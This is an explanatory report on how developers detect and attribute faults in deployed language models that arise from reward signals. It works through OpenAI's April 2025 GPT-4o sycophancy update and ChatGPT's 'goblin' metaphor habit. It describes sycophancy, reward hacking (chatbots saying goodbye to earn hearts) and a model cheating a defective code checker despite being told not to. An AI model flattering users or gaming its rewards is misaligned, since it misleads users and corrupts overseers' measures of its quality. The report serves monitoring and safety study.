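# Monitoring deployed AI models for misbehavior caused by reward models

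## How reward errors reach users, and what monitoring measures

Developers train large language models partly on scores. The model answers many prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. When the scoring system overrates something such as flattery, the model can learn a habit that nobody intended, called a reward-induced fault. Some of these faults pass every test and are discovered only in use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published accounts of two. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that flattered users and that the company withdrew within days. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes goblin metaphors that spread through ChatGPT's answers.

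Monitoring means checking a released model for faults caused by its reward model, using users' conversations, complaints and experiments on live traffic. Developers do most of it because they hold the conversations and training records, and most of the published evidence comes from their own reports. Comparing monitoring methods requires knowing how long a fault went unnoticed, what share of the faulty answers each method could have caught, and whether anyone showed that a reward caused the fault.

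### Training after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. OpenAI next trains it to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update shifts the model toward responses like the better-rated ones and away from responses like the worse-rated ones.

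A reward signal is any score that does this job. OpenAI lists signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and giving one more weight reduces the influence of the others. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on a score for how much users would like the answer. Helpfulness fell by 4% when that last weight was 0.1 and by 16% when it was 0.3. A new signal can therefore do harm just by weakening another signal that had limited a bad behavior, which OpenAI gave as part of its explanation for the flattering update.

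Many scores come from a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out the usual recipe: people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model so that preferred answers score higher. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning the comparison:

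P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 0.2 means that people would pick A about 55 times in 100.

### How a small error becomes a common habit

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that contains a mistake, and the model has two possible answers. They explain the mistake equally well, but one begins by calling the plan brilliant. The praise is undeserved, so it should not raise the answer's score. The raters nevertheless picked the flattering answer 55 times in 100, and the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. Before reinforcement learning, the model writes the flattering answer 10% of the time.

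*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the result of training in the ideal case. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a higher β gives reward more weight relative to that penalty. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score). With only two answers, if the flattering one scores 0.2 higher, its odds are multiplied by e^(β × 0.2). Those odds start at 1 to 9 and change as follows for some invented values of β.

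| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reinforcement learning) | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 20 | 54.6 | 86% |

So raters who were nearly indifferent can produce a model that flatters most of the time. In the formula, a 0.2-point reward for praise has the same effect as a 0.2-point reward for being right.

The calculation is less exact for real models. If a model almost never flatters at the start, training has almost no flattery to amplify. Real answers also vary in more than one respect, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a sound average once β is large. Their formula describes a limit that real training only approaches.

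The researchers also checked how often public reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the top-scoring one. Generating more candidates increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and increased correction on the rest. Commercial developers use their own reward models, which may do better or worse. The split still matters for monitoring because a behavior can become more common in one part of the traffic and less common in another while the overall rate hardly changes.

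### Where the error can sit

The error may be in a learned reward model. Raters may have been biased, as in the business-plan example, or they may have judged well and the reward model generalized incorrectly from their judgments. Liu and colleagues note that many reward models do worse when questions come from a new domain, differ in difficulty or require a different reasoning format. Collecting more comparisons helps against random mistakes but does little against a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long stressful work could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove this shift from the reward. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, not as evidence that the effect occurs.

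User ratings fail in a different way, because training a chatbot on accurate predictions of them can still introduce a fault. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart from the user. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate of hearts. But people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Chatbots trained on the prediction said goodbye more often, and the version that gave it the most weight sometimes did so at every turn. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

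Rules and automated judges are the remaining source. A rule might check whether a program passes a set of tests or whether the final number in a calculation is right. An automated judge is a language model with instructions for scoring answers. If a program can pass the tests without solving the problem, the rule rewards the shortcut, and no human preference is involved. The nearest evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which compares leading models on tasks with exploitable instructions or checks. It reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploited such flaws, in coding and other tasks. Because these were test environments, the result is evidence about how the habit arises, but it doesn't measure how often the habit appears in ordinary use.

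Public reports often don't identify the source of a reward error. OpenAI says the flattering update had a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but doesn't say how it converted those ratings into scores. In the goblin case, OpenAI identifies a reward for a "Nerdy" personality but doesn't say whether a reward model, a judge or a rule produced it. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell which fix is needed. Skewed comparisons require new comparisons, a loophole requires a better rule, and a signal that accurately predicts the wrong thing needs to be given less weight or replaced.

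### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A useful account of a fault gives five dates:

1. Release, when the first users receive the model.
2. First signal, the earliest evidence of the fault, such as a complaint, a tester's remark or an odd figure on a chart.
3. Recognition, when the developer concludes that the model has a fault.
4. Cause found.
5. Repair, when users stop receiving the faulty behavior.

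Detection latency is the time from release to recognition of the problem. The time to find the cause and the time to repair the fault need separate figures, because a developer can be quick at one and slow at another. These steps also don't always happen in this order. OpenAI reports that some testers of the flattering update felt that something was slightly off before release, that it recognized the problem three days after the rollout began, and that it started the rollback a day later, before it had settled on a cause.

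The date of the first signal helps explain a long latency. If no signal appeared for months after release, nobody was looking in the right place. More monitoring would not have helped much if a signal came early but people discounted it and recognized the problem only later. For example, OpenAI measured a sharp rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025 but did not find it especially alarming at the time.

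These dates are less exact than they look. Developers release models in stages, and a habit that builds up over several models has no single release date. Companies recognize the problem internally, so outsiders usually have to rely on the company's account of when that happened.

### What share of faulty answers a method can catch

A monitoring method's coverage is the product of three numbers: the share of faulty answers that occur in the traffic it includes, the fraction of that traffic it samples, and the grader's recall. A grader is a language model with fixed instructions for labeling a particular fault, and its recall is the share of the faulty answers it reads that it labels as faulty.

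Suppose users receive 100 million answers in a week and 20 in every 100,000 are faulty, or 20,000 in total. The developer examines only consumer chats whose users permit it, and 60% of the faulty answers are in those chats. It samples 1% of them, and its grader has a recall of 80%. Coverage is therefore 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0048, so the developer can expect to catch 96 faulty answers that week, enough to notice the fault and estimate its rate. If the fault occurred only once in 10 million answers, the developer would catch one about every 21 weeks at the same coverage.

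The 60% has to be a share of faulty answers, not of all traffic. If the fault arises almost entirely when programmers use the model through other software, a developer that doesn't monitor that traffic could read nearly every consumer chat and still have coverage close to zero.

Recall is harder to measure than the other two numbers because it requires a set of answers whose faults someone has already found by other means. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues calculate that any new kind of fault in at least 0.00286% of answers, about 3 in 100,000, would almost certainly appear ten times or more in a sample of about 700,000 ChatGPT answers from OpenAI's own monitoring. The calculation assumes, rather than shows, that the search would always notice such a fault. The threshold also doesn't apply to business accounts, coding products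 or conversations with attached files, which the sample left out.

Coverage doesn't measure false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one sound answer in a thousand would flag about 100 sound answers in every 100,000 it reads, along with 16 of the 20 faulty ones. Someone has to separate the faulty answers from the sound ones before the number of flags is meaningful.

### From symptom to cause

If monitoring shows that the share of answers opening with praise has doubled in a month, a reward may be the cause. But the developer may also have changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before each conversation. A bug in the serving software may be sending some requests to an older model or cutting off part of the instructions. The users may also have changed. For example, if 10% of answers in emotional-support conversations open with praise, against 1% elsewhere, and support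 conversations grow from 10% to 30% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.9% to 3.7% even though the model hasn't changed.

Misbehavior rates vary a good deal even without a new model. For the median category of misbehavior in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found more variation while a single model was in service than between that model and an adjacent one in the series. They note that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments after release confound the comparison.

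Some rival explanations are cheap to check. The developer can rerun the same prompts through the same model with the old and the new instructions, or compare rates within a single kind of conversation. Attribution, which means showing that a particular reward signal caused the behavior, requires three findings:

- On the same task, the reward gives higher scores to answers that show the behavior than to answers that do not.
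- The behavior becomes more common as training on that reward proceeds.
- The behavior becomes less common when the developer repeats the training without that reward and changes nothing else.

Higher scores for answers that show a behavior are weak evidence that the reward signal caused it, because the signal may carry too little weight to matter, or the answers may have scored well for some other quality. If the behavior becomes more common during training while several signals are active, it can be unclear which one is responsible. Removing the reward is the most informative test, but it requires another training run. Switching the reward off for the next model is not a substitute, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI describes how a habit can pass on this way.

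The heart-reaction experiment nearly meets the whole standard. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, assigned users to them at random and collected at least a million prompts for each. The share of answers containing "bye" was 0.72% at a weight of 0, 2.0% at 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.3. Random assignment rules out a change in users as the cause of the increase, and the version with zero weight shows what happens without the reward. The evidence on scores is weaker because it consists of a few pairs of answers to the same prompt rather than a systematic comparison. The "bye" figures also come from finished models, so they show that the rate rises with the weight on the reward, but not whether it rises during training.

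## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI has published unusually exact dates for the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but much less about the cause. The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first public account of the fault, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a short-lived fault could reach a very large audience.

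The updated model praised almost anything. A user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got the reply that the idea "has potential," according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also found more serious behavior, with responses that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

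### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which required no retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep ChatGPT stable during the switch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the earlier version by Tuesday and paying users were due to get it later that day.

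| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start of rollout to recognition | April 24–27 | 3 days |
| End of rollout to recognition | April 25–27 | 2 days |
| Recognition to new system prompt | April 27 | Same day |
| Recognition to start of rollback | April 27–28 | 1 day |
| Recognition to end of rollback | April 27–29 | 2 days |
| Start of rollout to end of rollback | April 24–29 | 5 days |
| Recognition to detailed account of suspected cause | April 27–May 2 | 5 days |

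On April 28, OpenAI's teams started examining what had gone into the update, and on May 2 the company still called its explanation an early assessment. The last interval therefore does not measure how long OpenAI took to find the cause.

### What public complaints contributed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on Friday, April 25, before the weekend of monitoring began. He agreed with a post on X that called GPT-4o "very yes-man like lately" and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's first article, dated April 26, also reports that he admitted the new version "glazes too much," slang for excessive praise. Examples of the model's sycophancy spread across social media over the weekend. Late on Sunday, about 48 hours after announcing the update, Altman wrote that "the last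 couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*.

An accurate description of the fault had reached the head of OpenAI two days before the date the company gives for recognizing it. Complaints probably sped up the decision. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, and it later thanked people for speaking up. But it hasn't said how much of the feedback came from public posts rather than ratings inside ChatGPT, and it published no figures from those two days. Outsiders can't tell whether staff would have reached the same conclusion by Sunday without the outcry.

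In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The new version was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, according to the company's June 6 release note, which is reproduced in *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. The note gives no cause for the increase, so the case is evidence about detection only. OpenAI was already counting flagged content, but it has not described an equivalent count of flattering answers for the April update.

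### Why the checks before release missed it

OpenAI separately tests many small training changes, combines the promising ones into one model, and then reviews that model for release. For the April update, engineers built many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Employees called the eventual winner HH.

The first checks were offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts. They covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI later concluded that these evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that overpraises a business plan would pass them.

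No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but release decisions didn't yet take their work into account. Such an evaluation was already technically feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have had sycophancy tests, and in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asks what they would have shown. A score would have helped only if OpenAI had decided in advance how much sycophancy was too much to release.

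**A/B tests.** An A/B test gives some users the new model while others keep the old one, and compares the two groups, much as in the heart-reaction experiment. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back each day.

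The test was probably large enough. OpenAI says only that it used a small number of users, but 0.1% of 500 million would be 500,000 people. All the outcomes OpenAI names reflect whether people liked the model or kept using it. In experiments, people often prefer answers that flatter them, so the fault registered as an improvement. The test included plenty of sycophantic answers but had no measure that would identify them as faulty, and adding more users wouldn't have changed that.

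OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users twice in the update, as a reward signal in training and then as a measure of success in the A/B test. The ratings in the test were therefore a poor check on the training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and the A/B test then records more approval. A thumbs-down is more informative, and OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong, but a user who enjoys undeserved praise has no reason to give one. Each rating also covers only a single answer. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

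The two accounts of the expert testers' warning differ. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought the model, HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, OpenAI had a correct diagnosis before release and chose to discount it.

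The accounts agree that OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Only the testers, who read the model's answers and judged them, detected the fault, and theirs was the only check that didn't produce a numerical score.

### The suspected mechanism

The update included changes to memory, the freshness of the data and the use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

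An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, while a second group of signals, closer to users' tastes, scores it 0.5 points above. If the second group carries 20% of the weight, the flattering answer is still behind:

0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14

At 40% of the weight, it comes out ahead:

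0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

Two changes that each move 20% of the weight would both look safe when tested separately. Together, they would make training favor flattery, and reinforcement learning can make a behavior common even when its advantage is small.

OpenAI hasn't published the evidence needed to confirm this account. Its two statements contain no comparison of the scores that flattering and plain answers received, no measurements of sycophancy during training, and no experiment that repeated the training without the thumbs signal. The rollback is evidence that something in the update made the model more flattering, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they don't describe a test that established this. OpenAI says that memory makes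 sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

For a few days, the system prompt seemed a plausible cause of the sycophancy. After the Sunday night fix, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) obtained leaked copies of both versions. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe," and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." OpenAI later said that the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction can suppress a habit that came from training, so the success of a new prompt is little evidence of where the habit began.

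It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. Its first statement describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, but the second describes this feedback as a reward signal added in this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use of data the company had been collecting for years. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

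### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI described that version's behavior as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too, and that OpenAI didn't want to go further back and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. eWeek also traced the problem to the March 27 update. The X user who complained on April 25 about the model's manner "lately" may have been describing GG, since HH finished rolling out only that day.

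Measured from March 27, recognition took 31 days instead of three. The repair is harder to date. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, and that prompts have a more limited effect than further training. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically to be less sycophantic, became available on August 7, 133 days after the March update. These longer figures are uncertain because OpenAI has published no sycophancy rate for GG. If GG had a milder form of the fault, the five-day repair removed only the April increase and left the rest in place for months.

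Earlier warnings came in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At that time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases show why it mattered that investigators weren't looking for distress, though they don't establish that a reward signal caused any of the crises.

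Public posts might have pointed to the problem sooner. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analyzed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that two topics, using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attached to it, began to grow soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They then ran a monitoring method over the posts in date order. The method compares new posts with earlier ones and limits the chance of a false alarm however long it runs. It detected the growth as early as October 2024, about six months before the rollback. However, they ran this test after everyone knew which topics had turned out to matter. Emotional attachment is also different from sycophancy, so an alert would have given OpenAI a reason to examine those conversations but wouldn't have shown what was wrong with the model.

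### Promised changes and later evidence

OpenAI's two statements contain a long list of promises. Outsiders can check some of them against later publications.

| Promise in April and May 2025 | Public evidence since |
|---|---|
| Let behavior problems stop a launch, even on testers' judgment alone | Hard to check, because a canceled launch may leave no public trace |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction | Hard to check, because these are internal decisions |
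| Evaluate sycophancy before release | Scores for GPT-4o and two GPT-5 models, August 2025 |
| Improve A/B tests | Sycophancy measured in live answers, August 2025 |
| Look for faults beyond sycophancy | New tests covering emotional reliance, October 2025 |
| Announce small updates, with known limitations | Notes on changes of tone in January and February 2026 |
| Offer a choice of personalities | "Candid," "quirky" and "friendly" options by late 2025 |

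The GPT-5 system card has the most direct evidence. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In offline evaluations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. Similar A/B tests in April had made a sycophantic model look better, but they did not include a direct measure of sycophancy.

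It is hard to tell how much difference users would notice, because OpenAI gave no absolute rate. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 1,000 sycophantic answers per 100,000 to 310, or from 100 to 31. OpenAI called the live figures preliminary. The comparison was with the GPT-4o version then in service, and no published score exists for the withdrawn update. Training on a sycophancy score can also lead to reward hacking, since a model may learn forms of flattery that the scorer doesn't recognize. Testing with a different measure from the one used in training would help rule this out, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it did so.

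OpenAI later widened its testing to related faults. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The addendum reports 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations.

OpenAI has also announced small changes that it might previously have made quietly. An entry in its *Model Release Notes* dated January 22, 2026, describes a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The entry describes the intended benefit but lists no known limitations, although OpenAI had promised to include them. On February 10, OpenAI announced another update to the model, intended to make its tone more measured and grounded.

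After GPT-5's release, users made the opposite complaint from the one in April. Many found the new model cold and wanted GPT-4o back. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about the release between August 7 and 14, or 27% of that week's posts, and at least 30% of them involved therapy, companionship or a sense of emotional loss. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and that in October Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. A developer that measured misbehavior by the volume of complaints would have judged the less sycophantic model to be the faulty one. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026.

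## Tracing ChatGPT's "goblin" habit to one reward signal

From GPT-5.1 onward, ChatGPT increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors that didn't need them. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "ovens are filthy little goblins." OpenAI had given only a probable cause for the flattering update, but in a post of April 29, 2026, it identified a particular reward behind the goblin habit and described measurements that connect the two. Although this fault was trivial, the same steps could help trace a serious one.

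### The first count

After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, expressions that a model repeats whether or not the context calls for them. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

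The complaints were about tone, and the list included the two words only because one employee had noticed them. A word count finds nearly every use of the words on its list but misses all other words. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but it doesn't mention counting them in November.

A rise of 175% means use was 2.75 times its earlier level. Longer answers could account for some of that, because they give any word more chances to appear. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting answer length for this reason. But longer answers alone should have raised the use of both words by about the same percentage. The gap between 175% and 52% suggests a more specific cause, such as a change in the model's style or in what users asked about.

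Wu and colleagues also separate two rates that a simple count runs together:

- Incidence = answers containing the word ÷ all answers
- Unwarranted incidence = answers in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate ÷ all answers

ChatGPT should mention goblins to a user who is planning a fantasy game, so only uses without a good reason count as the fault. Measuring those takes more work than counting every use, because someone has to read the answers. The distinction mattered for "frog", because OpenAI found that most uses were legitimate. Its November figures for "goblin" and "gremlin" include all uses, legitimate or not.

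OpenAI didn't find the level of use alarming and did nothing more about it for several months. The growth was a better reason for concern than the level, because three consecutive releases that each multiplied use by 2.75 would have raised it about 21-fold.

### Splitting traffic by personality

Employees and users both noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to use playful language to undercut pretension. When OpenAI split its traffic by personality, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions.

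Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7 times the average
- All other traffic: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34 times the average

Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many "goblin" mentions as other responses. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. The same reasoning makes a bug that affected all users less likely.

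The split helped narrow the search, but it couldn't show that a reward was responsible. Any model will produce some odd metaphors when a prompt asks for playful language, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt partly explains the habit. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more about games and fantasy. OpenAI suspected training because the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next.

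This analysis was easy for OpenAI, which already knew which setting produced each response. OpenAI describes it as the first link to the root cause, so the company presumably hadn't tried it in November. If the mentions were already concentrated in Nerdy by then, splitting them by setting might have saved months.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI looked for reward signals that favored the words "goblin" and "gremlin". It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare model answers from reinforcement learning that contained either word with answers to the same task that contained neither.

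Comparing scores only among responses to the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. Fantasy stories often mention goblins. If they also score higher than tax advice, goblins will appear to raise the score across all tasks even if no reward favors them. Suppose instead that a model writes eight explanations of how a computer sorts a list. If the two that mention goblins average 0.70 on some reward and the other six average 0.62, the subject can't explain the difference of 0.08.

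In OpenAI's comparison, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't say how large the advantage was or how much weight the reward carried. Even a small advantage can make a behavior common, as the business-plan example showed, but the effect depends on the reward's weight.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, responses with the words would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time for a single reward. A search through ten rewards would turn up at least one such result about 12% of the time. Coincidence is still a poor explanation, because the reward that stood out belonged to the same personality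 in which the mentions were concentrated.

It is less clear whether the reward favored the words themselves or a playful style that often included them. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the saved answers and rescoring them, but it doesn't report having done so. Either way, training would make "goblin" more common, because reinforcement learning strengthens the whole answer, not just the part that earned the score. The difference matters for the fix because, if the reward favored playful imagery in general, filtering out creature words while keeping the reward would encourage some other verbal habit.

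### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

A third of the mentions came from responses outside the Nerdy setting, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 780 to 2,340 mentions per 100,000 answers, the rate without it might triple from 10 to 30.

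OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from Nerdy training. That is plausible, because the same model answers under every prompt, and an update that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. But a different reward, active under all prompts, could also have caused the matching growth in both rates.

Experiments on small open models show that such transfer can happen, and that it depends on the model's earlier training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to imitate answers that always included the word "goblin." In some runs the training examples had no system prompt. In others they had one of several fixed prompts, including the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The researchers then counted goblins under the training prompt and under others. These are their results, averaged over three of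 the fixed prompts:

| Goblin training | Answers with "goblin" under the fixed prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the fixed prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the fixed prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with only a fixed prompt kept the goblin habit almost entirely within that prompt. When the model had first been trained on goblins with no system prompt, the same fixed-prompt training raised the goblin rate outside that prompt by about 22 points, from 46.4% to 68.0%. If ChatGPT's ordinary style already included some goblin mentions, the effect of later rewards for the Nerdy personality may have spread more easily.

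These models learned by imitation, so the results don't show how a habit taught by a reward would spread. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a defective checker, which accepted any test function that ran without an error, even an empty one. The model trained only under a prompt describing it as an expert Python programmer. Its rate of cheating rose from zero to 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. A habit rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread to others almost undiminished, and explicitly forbidding it may not stop it.

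The researchers compared the models' internal activity under each prompt with their activity under no system prompt. Habits generally spread further when the two were similar. The correlation between how much the activity differed and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Because this comparison can be made before training, a developer might use it to decide which personality rewards need checking under other prompts, though the researchers warn that it gives only a relative ranking.

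### How reused answers carry a habit forward

Developers often reuse a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training that teaches by example. OpenAI describes a loop in which this practice strengthens a tic:

1. A reward favors playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain goblins.
3. The model writes goblins more often during training.
4. Developers put some of its answers into fine-tuning data.
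5. The model that learns from the data becomes more likely to write goblins.

The fourth step can remove an answer from its original setting. If a saved answer appears in the new data without the Nerdy prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. The same can happen if developers use the saved answers in comparisons to train a reward model and the goblin answers tend to win. In either case, a later model can acquire the habit without receiving the original reward.

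When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin," and on further investigation it found mentions of raccoons and pigeons too. The model could have learned the habit from these examples, but how much they contributed is unknown, because OpenAI doesn't report what share of the data they made up or any result from training on the same data without them.

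### Four months from count to cause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 launches, and OpenAI counts "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| March 2026 | After GPT-5.4's launch, OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality |
| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 launches, and OpenAI publishes its explanation |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 models replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT |

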